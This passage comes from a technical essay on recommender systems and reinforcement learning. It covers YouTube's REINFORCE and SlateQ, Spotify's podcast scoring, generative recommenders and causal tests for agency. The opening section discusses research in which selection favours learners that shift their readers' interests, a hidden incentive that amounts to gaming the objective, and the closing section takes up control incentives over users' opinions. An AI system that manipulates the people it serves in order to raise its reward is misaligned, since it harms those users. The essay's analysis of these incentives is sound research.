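Some of this may be a by-product of better predictions. A more accurate recommender is more likely to rank articles that readers like at the top, and those articles raise loyalty most. The researchers therefore also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. The learners with selection had caused less shift than the others when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. But accuracy here depends on the audience as well as the learner's strength, because an audience of one type is easier to predict. Some learners may have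 passed 60% because their readers had already changed.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shifts in the news service, and it impaired learning in trials without selection. The researchers think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge. A recommender that has learned to serve mostly sports readers may do badly when it moves to a copy in which most readers want politics. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the same rewards apply in every copy.

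### How much the simulation shows

The researchers built the shifts into the environment, as they acknowledge. Each visit makes a reader's type more interested in what it has just seen, regardless of the recommender's goal. If the type also likes the top articles, it becomes more likely to visit again, so the audience would probably narrow under many recommenders. The experiment shows that selection can speed up or enlarge a shift, but not that real readers respond this way.

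The results also depend on the chosen rates of change. They held when the initial mix of readers was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. The researchers conjecture that if interests change too quickly, the learners must keep relearning what readers want, and the outer loop has less opportunity to exploit the shift.

A more important limit for real services is that the algorithm copied parameters, as it also did in the unit tests. The REINFORCE outer loop adjusted parameters directly, so none of these experiments tested an outer loop that chooses only settings and leaves the parameters to ordinary training. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the news simulation, or a version that separates selecting settings from selecting parameters.

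### A/B tests as an outer loop

When companies run A/B tests on recommenders, they divide users at random into groups, give each group a different version, and usually keep the version with the best results. Old logs are a poor substitute for these tests because the previous recommender influenced what the logs contain, as *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Towards the D-Optimal Online Experiment Design for Recommender Selection* (2021) proposes treating the choice of a model as a bandit problem, with each candidate recommender as one option.

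Repeated A/B testing fits what Gilbert and colleagues call "human-driven RL" in their 2022 white paper, because the company deploys a version, measures a reward and uses the result to decide what to deploy next. But an engineer who learns that a version wins by driving readers away can reject it, whereas population-based training would copy it.

In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an outer loop at YouTube that automates much of this work. One agent, built on Google's Gemini language models, proposes changes and scores them on past data. Another decides which candidates to test on live users and when to stop unpromising tests. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final results. Wang and colleagues write the agents' task as finding

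Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ))

where Φ is a configuration of the system, θ*(Φ) is the set of parameters that training produces with that configuration, and M stands for the business metrics measured on live users. The search must also respect limits such as training cost. A configuration includes the training algorithm, the structure of the network and the definition of the reward.

The agents select configurations and do not copy parameters between models, so their loop is less direct than population-based training. It can still favour a version that changes its users. Suppose a news service has a setting for how strongly it favours topics a reader has clicked before. If a high value gradually makes readers more interested in those topics, and this raises clicks, the agents may select that value after a month-long test without anyone knowing why it performed best. However, selection can exploit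 only the effects that the available configurations produce, while copying parameters can preserve any behaviour a model happens to learn.

The YouTube agents can change the reward, which gives them more influence than changing a setting such as the learning rate would. In one case, they adjusted four settings of the reward in two weeks, using only results from live users. The change raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01% to 0.08%. A company with as many users as YouTube can thus select on differences far too small for most academic experiments to detect. The agents also run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual process. In the unit tests, larger groups of candidates made failure more likely, so running more experiments could make it more likely here too.

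The YouTube results do not test the 2020 argument directly, because the ranking model already uses reinforcement learning and is not meant to be myopic. Wang and colleagues also report business metrics but not changes in users' interests, so it is unclear whether any of the gains came from changing users. *EvoRec* (2026) proposes similar automation, in which four agents keep revising a recommender without human intervention. If such a system scores its candidates only on old logs, users' reactions to a new candidate cannot affect which one it selects.

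### Test length

A/B tests also differ from the news simulation in how long they last. Suppose readers consistently click on 10% of the articles that model A shows them. Model B starts at 9.7%, but its click rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week because it favours a topic that readers slowly come to like. Both models rank articles only by the predicted chance of an immediate click.

| Length of test | Model A, average | Model B, average | Model B, final week |
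|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 4 weeks | 10% | 9.85% | 10.0% |
| 7 weeks | 10% | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| 12 weeks | 10% | 10.25% | 10.8% |

If the company compares averages, it selects A in any test shorter than seven weeks and B in any longer one. If it compares only the final week, it selects B in any test of five weeks or longer. Population-based training in the unit tests also used the result at the last step of each interval.

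Short tests would hide the incentive to change readers, but they would also hide benefits that readers welcome. In the earlier example of Ana's film choices, a one-evening test would select the thriller and a three-evening test would select the trilogy. Short tests also don't always hide the incentive. Even with an interval of one step, selection favoured cooperation because each learner continued in the environment that its past actions had changed. The same could happen if a company ran a series of short tests and kept the same people on the same version. Model B's readers would start the sixth one-week test with the interests they had developed during the first five, so B would win.

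*Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice* (2024) calls A/B testing the gold standard for measuring performance, but notes that it assumes the type of users who arrive and how they respond stay constant. A recommender that changes its users violates this assumption. In the example, a four-week test correctly measures which model gets more clicks in four weeks, but its result is wrong for the following year.

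### How companies assign users

How the company assigns users to versions also affects whether a delayed effect counts in a model's favour. *Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tests of recommendations shown below articles, in which each user sees only one version throughout the test. If version B changes a reader's interests, her later clicks during the test also count towards B's results.

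The company could instead pick a version at random for every visit. Readers would still come to like B's topic, but more slowly because they would see B only half the time. If their new interest raises clicks equally under both versions, A stays 0.3 points ahead every week, and the company selects A however long the test lasts. This works much like context swapping, because both versions gain clicks when one of them changes a reader's interests. It may even work better than context swapping did in the news simulation, since all the readers see both versions instead of dividing into separate populations.

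Pinterest has a system that chooses how much weight its ranking gives to different predicted outcomes, and it randomises these weights for some individual requests. According to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), up to 1.25% of requests get a random combination of weights, and the system learns from the results. If it learned only from a user's response to each request, it would not come to favour weights because they gradually changed her interests.

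Which version wins also depends on how the company measures success. Suppose each version starts with 1,000 readers. Under A, everyone stays and the model predicts 70% of their choices correctly. Under B, 200 hard-to-predict readers leave and the model predicts 75% of the remaining readers' choices correctly. B has higher accuracy among active readers, but if each of them makes one choice, A makes 700 correct predictions and B only 600. Dividing correct predictions by the number of readers originally assigned to each version would therefore remove this incentive to drive people away. Selecting on total viewing or return visits would usually remove it too, but might favour versions that make people use the service more than they would like.

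### Tests that share training data

Random assignment does not fully separate two versions if both train on everyone's data. If model B recommends one topic more often, its readers click on that topic more, and model A then learns from those clicks and shows the topic more often to its own readers. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. It can favour one version, because the two may not benefit equally from each other's data.

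They found signs of this bias in a test that assigned whole countries to either the old or the new version of a large recommender. The new version promoted recently published content. Among countries that kept the old version, those whose content overlapped more with that of the countries given the new one had higher engagement with the promoted items. This suggests that data from the new version had influenced the old one's recommendations.

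Brennan and colleagues compare three ways to reduce the bias. A company can train each version only on its own users' data, assign groups of similar users to the same version, or divide both users and items between the versions. All three helped in simulations, but separate training data can cause a new bias because each version has less to learn from, and this may affect one more than the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete isolation is often infeasible.

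Brennan and colleagues think a test should measure the feedback loop within each version and suppress the loop between versions. That is sensible if the aim is to predict what would happen after a full launch. But it also gives a version full credit for gains it made by changing its own users. If the versions had shared data, part of those gains would have passed to its rival.

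## YouTube and Spotify, recommenders built as reinforcement learning

A company that selects recommenders by A/B tests can unintentionally reward delayed effects on users. YouTube and Spotify have also deliberately built recommenders to count users' later behaviour, and their engineers describe these as reinforcement learning. These systems share much of their machinery with an ordinary retrained preference model, so comparing them shows fairly exactly what the ordinary model lacks.

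### Watch time from a single impression

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a two-stage system in which a candidate generator picks a small set of videos from the catalogue and a ranking model orders them. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), the aim was to maximise expected watch time per impression (one display of a video to one user). Ranking by click probability would have favoured deceptive videos that people soon abandon.

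A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), calls the technique weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which are clicks divided by non-clicks. In the weighted version, each click counts in proportion to the time the user then spent watching. When clicks are rare, the weighted odds are close to the average watch time per impression. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for six minutes on average. The weighted odds are 300/950, or 0.32, and the true average is 300/1,000, or 0.30 minutes.

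This is supervised learning with a one-step horizon. If the film service ranked by watch time per impression, Ana would get the thriller and not the trilogy. More frequent retraining would not change this, because the label on each training example covers only the film she clicked.

### A policy trained on the next few hours

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a later YouTube candidate generator, trained with the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE. The user's state is a list of numbers, s, which a neural network updates as the user's history grows. An action is a video, chosen from millions. The policy gives each video a probability proportional to e^(s·v), where v is a list of numbers that represents the video. The immediate reward depends on what the user did with the recommendation, and is zero if she didn't click.

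For each logged recommendation, training adds up the discounted rewards that followed, then raises the recommendation's probability in proportion to this total, called the return. A short video that leads Ana into two hours of viewing can therefore receive much more credit than its own watch time would give it, whereas the 2016 ranker would credit those two hours only to the later videos. The credit for any one recommendation is crude, since Ana might have watched for two hours anyway, so the method needs a lot of data to average out such coincidences.

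Chen and colleagues sum rewards over only 4 to 10 hours and apply the discount factor γ to reduce random variation. Ana's three evenings span more time than that. If the reward were minutes watched, this system would pick the thriller too.

### Weighting the logs of earlier policies

REINFORCE is designed for training data that come from the policy it is updating. At YouTube, the data come from versions of the policy that were in use hours earlier and from other recommenders on the same site. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with ten simulated items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. An old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Uncorrected training gives each item a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by its old probability, so the items with rewards of 5 and 6 get 13.6% each and the best item gets only 4.5%. Training that corrects for the old policy's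 choices converges on always choosing the best item.

The correction multiplies each example by

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where π is the probability that the new policy would recommend video a in state s, and β is the probability that the older policies would have. It is a relative of the inverse propensity weighting at the news site. Suppose older policies recommended a certain documentary to users like Ana 1% of the time, and the new policy would do so 4% of the time. The weight is 4, so a logged return of 30 minutes counts as 120. A thriller whose probability has fallen from 20% to 5% gets a weight of 0.25.

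YouTube has no record of β, because many recommenders contribute to the log and some always make the same recommendation in the same situation. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second output of the network to estimate it from the logged choices. They also cap the weight at e³, about 20, so a video whose chance of being recommended rose from 0.1% to 4% counts about 20 times instead of 40. When they raised the cap to e⁵, about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that without a tight cap the policy can overfit to a few logged videos that happened to earn high rewards.

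An exact correction would also multiply by the corresponding ratio for each later recommendation in the window, and adjust for how often each policy brings users into each state. Chen and colleagues leave these factors out because their product would vary wildly. This introduces some bias, because the documentary's return still depends partly on what older policies showed after it. If the new policy would follow the documentary with something better, the log contains little evidence of that.

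### Filling a page

A policy trained to choose one video puts nearly all its probability on the best one, but YouTube has a whole page to fill. The top-K adjustment assumes that the system draws K times from the policy and removes duplicates. A video then appears with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Differentiating this with respect to π gives an extra multiplier for the training weight, K(1 − π)^(K−1). With the K of 16 that YouTube used, it works out as follows:

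| Probability per draw | Chance of appearing on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
| 4% | 48% | 8.7 |
| 20% | 97% | 0.56 |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 0.0005 |

The documentary's total weight is thus about 4 × 8.7, or 35. Once a video is nearly certain to be on the page, training stops promoting it, which leaves probability for other videos. In a simulation with two slots, Chen and colleagues gave two items rewards of 10 and 9 and the other eight rewards of 1 each. The ordinary correction put almost all the probability on the best item. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimates from the published chart that the top-K adjustment gave the two good items roughly 60% and 40%.

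The adjustment assumes that a user engages with at most one item on the page, and that an item's return doesn't depend on its neighbours. Both simulations are bandit problems, because the actions have no effect on later states. Neither correction requires users to change, so a service with no interest in long-term effects could use both methods.

### What the YouTube tests compared

Chen and colleagues tested each change on live users:

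| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploratory data | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K adjustment | +0.85% | −0.16% |

In the first test, YouTube gave 5% of users pages drawn partly at random from the policy's probabilities, and trained a model on a mixture that included those users' data. Random drawing alone had no significant effect on watch time. In the second test, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most-nominated videos, which is good evidence that the uncorrected system had been repeating its own past choices. With later versions, reducing K from 16 to 1 lowered watch time by 0.66%, and reducing K to 2 lowered watch time by 0.35%. According to the economics survey, each improvement became the baseline for the next test, so we can't add the effects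 together.

These results are weaker evidence about long horizons than the paper's framing might suggest. The new model and the baseline always used the same reward function, so no test compared a window of several hours with the reward from a single video. A separate ranking model also scored the candidates before anyone saw them, so a video the policy chose for its later effects could still lose its place to one likely to do better immediately.

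### SlateQ and the value of a list

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of YouTube's ranking stage. The existing ranker scored videos partly by their predicted immediate engagement. The new version replaced that prediction with an estimate of long-term engagement and kept the other predictions.

The main difficulty is the number of possible pages. The film service can choose three films out of 500 in more than 20 million ways, even if order doesn't matter, and it could never try them all on users like Ana. SlateQ avoids this with two assumptions: the user picks at most one item from the page, and both the reward and her next state depend only on what she picks. The long-term value of a page A in state s is then

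Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i)

where P(i | s, A) is the probability that she picks item i from that page, and Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value if she does. Picking nothing counts as one of the options. The service now has to estimate 500 item values instead of 20 million page values.

Here is an invented page for Ana, with a horizon of three evenings:

| Option | Chance she picks it | Minutes tonight | Minutes over three evenings |
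|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 30% | 100 | 140 |
| Trilogy | 20% | 60 | 180 |
| Documentary | 10% | 50 | 90 |
| Nothing | 40% | 0 | 40 |
| Whole page, on average | | 47 | 103 |

Suppose the service replaces the documentary with a film whose misleading poster makes it ten times as tempting. If Ana picks it, she watches for 50 minutes and is annoyed enough to stay away for the next two evenings. Her chance of picking it is 53%, and her chances of picking the thriller and the trilogy fall to 16% and 11%. The page now brings 48.4 minutes tonight, slightly more than before, but only 75.8 over the three evenings. A ranker that maximises tonight's minutes would make the swap, but SlateQ would not.

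Its second assumption would fail if the poster annoyed Ana even when she chose something else. Ie and colleagues accept that items a user doesn't choose can still influence that user, but expect the effect to be small in many services.

### One extra term in the label

The method of learning Q̄ brings SlateQ very close to the film service's Sunday retraining. When a user clicks a video, the label for that example is

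r + γ Σ P(j | s′, A′) Q̄(s′, j)

The first part is the immediate engagement, which is all an ordinary watch-time model would use. The second is the estimated value of her next page, A′, given the state s′ in which she returns. An older copy of the network, which engineers update from time to time, produces that estimate. The rest of the method is regression. In the live test, the network had the same structure and inputs as the production ranker.

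Ie and colleagues describe periodic retraining on such labels as policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method that alternates between two steps. Fitting the model estimates the long-term value of the policy that produced the log, and ranking by the new estimates then improves on that policy. If γ is 0, the second part of the label disappears, leaving a retrained preference model. The film service therefore mainly lacks a label that includes the value of the user's state after its action. The service would also need some exploration for the repeated improvements to approach the best policy.

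In a simulation, ranking by immediate engagement produced 4.5% more engagement than random recommendations. The method from the live test produced 5.8% more than random, and the most thorough version, which assumed the best possible page at each later step, produced 9.7% more. The long-term methods recommended higher-quality items, which made sessions last longer. They still outperformed immediate ranking when simulated users read down the list instead of choosing in the way the method assumed.

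The live test ran for three weeks on a small share of YouTube home page users. Their engagement time was significantly higher than under the myopic ranker, but the paper gives the size of the gain only in a graph. This is better evidence for a longer horizon than Chen and colleagues' tests. However, it covers only one step of improvement, because each video's value was estimated on the assumption that the policy that produced the log would also choose later pages.

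Accounts differ on how far ahead the system looked. Maystre and colleagues understood the SlateQ work as optimising a single viewing session. But in their longer account of the live test, Ie and colleagues report training on pairs of consecutive visits to the home page, no matter how far apart, with a discount that depended on the time between them. They capped each user's sequence at an undisclosed number of days. A video could therefore earn credit for viewing on a later day.

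### Spotify's sixty-day podcast score

Spotify's problem with longer horizons was mostly noise. One recommendation accounts for a tiny part of what someone listens to in two months, so if it were credited with all of that listening, random variation would hide its effect. Maystre and colleagues also had to divide credit between the recommendation that introduced a podcast and later ones that reminded the listener of it. Different teams run the home page, the search page and the playlists, and each normally optimises its own short-term results.

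Their solution is to count only returns to the recommended show. For a podcast that a user has never tried, the score is

P(first stream | recommendation) × (1 + expected return days)

where return days are the days, out of the following 59, on which she listens to it again. Suppose Ana would try podcast A 10% of the time and return on two days, and podcast B 6% of the time and return on eight. A's score is 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 and B's is 0.06 × 9 = 0.54. A contextual bandit whose reward is an immediate stream recommends A, and Spotify's method recommends B.

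Supervised models provide both parts of the score. Engineers use least squares to fit the model that predicts the number of return days, with data from people who discovered the podcast more than 60 days earlier. Maystre and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the score is the recommendation's long-term value in the formal reinforcement-learning sense, even though no step in building it looks like reinforcement learning. Under the same assumptions, they prove that switching to this score is a policy iteration update.

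For a show that the user already follows, the method subtracts what would have happened anyway. Suppose Ana listens to a familiar podcast on 50% of the days when Spotify recommends it and 45% of the days when it does not. She would return on 20 later days if she listens today and on 19 if she doesn't. The recommendation is worth

(0.50 − 0.45) × (1 + 20 − 19) = 0.10

or less than either unfamiliar podcast. Without the subtraction it would be worth 0.50 × 21 = 10.5, and Ana's home page would fill up with shows she already listens to.

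To keep track of such histories, Spotify stores a "content-relationship state" for each user and show, and updates it daily based on whether the user listened. In the model, a recommendation has later effects only through this state, so a podcast that gave Ana a taste for other shows on the same subject would get no credit for that. The restriction probably also weakens the incentive to reshape people's general tastes, as long-horizon systems did in simulations, but the score still rewards a strong listening habit whether or not Ana is happy to have it.

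### Two tests on Spotify listeners

The first test covered twelve markets for one week. Each user got one recommendation from the 3 to 74 shows that editors had picked for her market, and Spotify then recorded her behaviour for 60 days. The four methods tested selected the same show for about 37% of users. Among the rest, the long-term method led to fewer first streams than the method that maximised them, but it increased listening to the recommended show by 81% and the number of days on which users listened to it by 32%. The median also rose by more than 80%, so a few enthusiasts did not account for the result. The predicted number of return days closely matched the actual number.

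The 81% increase for one show could have replaced listening to other shows, so the second test is more informative because it measured all podcast listening. For nine weeks, Spotify varied the order of a row of recommendations near the top of the home page, where tens of thousands of podcasts were eligible to appear. In the eighth week, people with the long-term ranking listened to podcasts for 1.7% more minutes overall. Over the first six weeks, listening to newly discovered shows rose by 6.2%, and 5.4% more people made a lasting discovery, defined as at least three days and two hours of listening to one show.

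These gains took weeks to develop, so an early measurement would have badly underestimated them. They support Maystre and colleagues' view that maximising immediate streams is not close to optimal for podcasts. More listening is still an indirect measure of satisfaction. Habits also form more easily around a weekly podcast than around a single film.

The contrast with a bandit also depends on how engineers describe the problem. If they defined the reward for first recommending a new podcast as the 60 days of visits to it, a bandit algorithm could maximise that reward and make the same choice. The difference matters more when recommendations interact. The value of recommending a familiar show today, for example, depends on what Ana has already heard and what she would do tomorrow without the recommendation, so engineers need to model her changing state.

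### Generative recommenders and fixed reward models

Since 2025, several large services have described generative recommenders, which produce short codes for items one piece at a time, much as a language model produces words. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, uses one called OneRec. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that OneRec raised total watch time by 1.68% and that it generates a complete list of recommendations, replacing the usual sequence of generating candidates and then ranking them. Kuaishou's engineers call this list a session, but that doesn't mean the system plans across several visits.

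After supervised training, companies often refine such models with reinforcement-learning methods borrowed from language models. *OneMall* (2026), on Kuaishou's shopping service, shows how this works:

1. The generator proposes several items for a logged situation.
2. The existing ranking model predicts how the user would respond to each item, and a formula combines the predictions into a reward.
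3. The software subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Training makes items with a positive result more probable and the others less so.

With rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the results are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A supervised preference model stands in for the environment during this procedure, so no user reacts to the proposals, and the generator learns to agree with the ranker. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) say that OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, achieve consistency with the reward model but do not optimise long-term reward.

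The method can still be useful. *GenRec* (2026) reports that the Chinese retailer JD tested its generator with and without reinforcement learning. Supervised training alone produced most of the gain, raising clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%. Adding reinforcement learning brought the increases to 9.5% and 8.7%, and JD deployed that version.

The choice of reward can matter more than the algorithm. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), adding a learned preference score called P-Score as the reward raised watch time by 0.21% on Kuaishou's main app and 0.71% on its Lite version, and slightly increased video views. Another reward setting raised watch time by 5% to 6% but cut video views by about 14%.

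A generator can also learn to score well on a reward model without pleasing users. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), a first version improved some of the reward scores offline, but none of its changes in live engagement were statistically significant. A second version limited the reinforcement-learning updates to examples where the reward model seemed reliable, and raised one measure of visits to item pages by 0.43%. The two versions ran in different weeks, each against its own baseline, so their results aren't directly comparable. They still suggest why a fixed reward model is a weaker substitute for an environment than it may look. In a real reinforcement-learning problem, the user's reaction corrects a mistaken estimate, but an error in a fixed reward model stays until someone refits it.

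### Which systems look beyond one list

Some of the newest systems get similar results with even less reinforcement learning. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses a model of click probability to steer Kuaishou's generator while it produces recommendations. In a two-week test, the click rate rose by 0.39% and watch time for live streams by 0.69%. The objective has the standard reinforcement-learning form, expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the original generator, but the method does not retrain the generator.

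*Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a generator tested on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace. The generator learns from teacher models' guidance on its own outputs. In a 15-day test in September and October 2026, sales were 3.4% higher than with the existing generator (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%). *DeGRe* (2026) describes a system at Taobao Flash Shopping that rearranges items to maximise the value of the whole list. It brought 1.0% more orders than an earlier reranking model. Unlike the film service's simple sort, this system accounts for how items on one page affect each other, but it does not plan for the customer's next visit.

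Matveev and colleagues at VK, a Russian internet company, optimize over a longer horizon. Their music recommender earns a reward for each like and for the share of each track that a user plays. These rewards are summed over an uninterrupted run of recommended tracks, with a discount factor of 0.9. The method also restores some of the later ratios that Chen and colleagues left out of the correction. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of four successive tracks, the full weight on the first is 2⁴ = 16 instead of 2. The researchers limit how many ratios they multiply to keep such weights from growing too large. They tested the method only on a public dataset with a model of user feedback, so its effect on real listeners is unknown.

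| System | What the training target counts | How far it looks | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2016 | Watch time from one impression | One video | Yes |
| YouTube, REINFORCE | User activity after a recommendation | 4 to 10 hours | Yes, but not of the horizon |
| YouTube, SlateQ | Engagement now plus the value of the next page | Several visits, up to an undisclosed number of days | Yes, against a myopic ranker |
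| Spotify | A first stream and returns to the same podcast | 60 days | Yes, against a myopic ranker |
| VK | Likes and listening | One run of recommended tracks | No |
| Kuaishou, OneRec | A reward model's score | One list | Yes |
| Taobao Flash Shopping | The estimated value of a list | One list | Yes |

Of these, SlateQ and Spotify's method clearly optimise across sessions. The REINFORCE system may do so when someone opens YouTube twice in a day. YouTube has continued to use reinforcement learning. Maystre and colleagues cite a later candidate generator that estimates long-term values, and Wang and colleagues describe a ranking model trained by reinforcement learning in their 2026 account of automated experiments.

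A discount factor above zero doesn't guarantee a long horizon either. Maystre and colleagues mention a news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4 per recommendation. A reward five recommendations later then counts for about 1% of its value, so rewards from Ana's next evening would hardly count. Spotify's least-squares model has no discount factor but predicts behaviour two months ahead. If Kuaishou's reward model predicted return days, the same one-step training procedure would start to favour items that bring people back.

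If engineers refit the reward models on users' reactions to the generator's latest lists, the service has the film service's Sunday loop with a reinforcement-learning step inside it. During that step, the reward models are fixed, and the generator can't affect users or learn how its lists will change next week's data. Over many rounds of refitting, it can affect both the users and the data.

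## Tests for counting a retrained recommender as reinforcement learning

Researchers use at least four tests to decide what counts as reinforcement learning, or as an agent, and many recommenders pass some but fail others. Under the broad test, a system counts if it has an action, an objective and adaptation. Under the problem test, it counts if its actions change later states. Under the method test, it counts if its algorithm estimates those changes and optimises over them. Under the causal test, it counts if it would change its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions.

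### The broad test

Gilbert and colleagues use the broad test to justify Reward Reports. Its main advantage is that it covers unplanned harm. Software that keeps sending patrols to the same streets may have a horizon of one step, but the results still affect people.

The objection, as with the weather service, is that almost any maintained model, even a spam filter, would then count as reinforcement learning. An engineer couldn't use such a broad label to predict how a particular model will behave.

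One reply is that reinforcement learning is used here as a lens for documenting systems, not for classifying them. Gilbert and colleagues apply the lens to "static" systems too and expect its usefulness to vary. They accept other kinds of machine learning as special cases only if one names the key assumptions, such as the horizon. This reply has some merit. Someone who documented the spam filter this way would have to explain how its actions affect its later data. They might then notice that users rarely open the spam folder, and so seldom correct the filter when it hides a genuine message.

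But with that reply, the label "reinforcement learning" no longer distinguishes one maintained model from another. If every maintained model can be viewed as reinforcement learning, the fact that MovieLens can be is no evidence that it plans or changes anyone's taste.

Describing a system as reinforcement learning can also leave out features that affect how people respond. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of software that advises doctors, who are more likely to follow a wrong recommendation if a paragraph of reasoning accompanies it. A description in terms of recommendations and rewards might omit that paragraph. Similarly, if we define MovieLens's action as an ordered list of ten films, we omit the predicted stars beside each title, which may influence users' ratings.

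The broad test is too narrow in one respect. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from an existing dataset without further contact with the environment. If a company deploys that policy and never updates it, the system fails the test because it doesn't adapt. VK's music recommender fails for this reason, since its developers tested it only on a public dataset, even though its algorithm adds up rewards over a run of tracks.

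A recommender can update infrequently and still count as reinforcement learning, so the film service's Sunday schedule doesn't disqualify it. The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues describes an approach between offline and online learning, in which a system collects a batch of data and learns as much as it can from that batch before collecting the next.

### The problem test

The problem test is probably the most practical one for a regulator, because an outsider can apply it without seeing any code. For example, Gauthier and colleagues found without X's help that its algorithmic feed changed which accounts people followed.

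However, a system can pass this test without learning anything. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, even a recommender that picked items at random changed the user's interests if the same items appeared repeatedly. A printed newspaper that slowly makes its readers angrier would pass too.

A looser version of the test also counts changes to later data, but every bandit problem would then pass, as the MovieLens case showed.

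### The method test

The method test is the most useful for predicting what a system will do next. In the watch-time example, we can tell whether the next update will raise or lower a high prediction only by looking at the training target.

The content of the training target matters more than the algorithm's name in deciding whether a retrained recommender counts as reinforcement learning. Spotify's podcast score counts, even though engineers fit part of it by least squares. A generator that learns by policy gradients to maximize a fixed reward model's score for one list at a time does not count.

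The test misses planning that happens outside the algorithm. According to the white paper, engineers often add rules for novelty, diversity and serendipity because preference models leave out how people's interest changes. Suppose the film service's engineers learn from a survey that people cancel after seeing too many heist films, so they allow only one on each page. The service gives up some clicks tonight to keep Ana subscribed next month, but its algorithm hasn't estimated any later effects.

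Checking whether the program estimates its effect on readers also misses cases where selection produces that effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, no part of the program estimated an effect on readers, but the outer loop could still select learners that changed readers.

### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would set different prices if customers reacted differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

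Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 90%, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The ordinary causal diagram is

choice → position → cheese

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

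Now suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse a chance to learn this. The two probabilities swap, so the mouse goes left. With the cheese back on the right, it would also switch to choosing left if the ice made it slip 75% of the time, because choosing left would then usually take it right. A second diagram shows what the mouse's decision rule depends on:

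slipperiness → decision rule ← usual place of the cheese

Arrows into a rule are possible evidence of an agent, but the rule might respond for some other reason. Kenton and colleagues check whether the response disappears when the choice no longer affects anything. If the mouse ended up in a random square whatever it chose, it would have no reason to keep track of the cheese. A similar experiment separates goals from means. If the mouse got cheese equally often in every square, it would stop adapting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

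Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and that experimenters can change every relevant part of the world. Nobody can change at will how millions of people respond to films, so for a working recommender the test is mostly a thought experiment, although researchers could run it in a simulator.

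The test is useful because it separates directed influence from accident. If MovieLens makes people fonder of westerns, it may do so only by accident, as a rock might block a pipe. As a test for reinforcement learning, though, it gives some odd results. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat works as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they classify the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts. YouTube's REINFORCE policy would therefore fail the test between updates, even though a thermostat together with its design process would pass.

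### Control incentives

If we already know that a system is an agent, we can ask which parts of the world it would gain by influencing. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, answer this with causal influence diagrams like the one that Kasirzadeh and Evans drew, in which one variable is the decision and one or more are the utility. In their recommender example, posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinion:

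posts → opinion → clicks

The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares the agent's actual expected utility with the expected utility it would have if a variable took the value that a different decision would have given it, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects. If the two differ under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable.

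Suppose a calm post leaves Ana's opinion mild and an angry post stirs it up. Her click rates, which are invented, are:

| | Mild opinion | Stirred-up opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 25% | 15% |
| Angry post | 20% | 40% |

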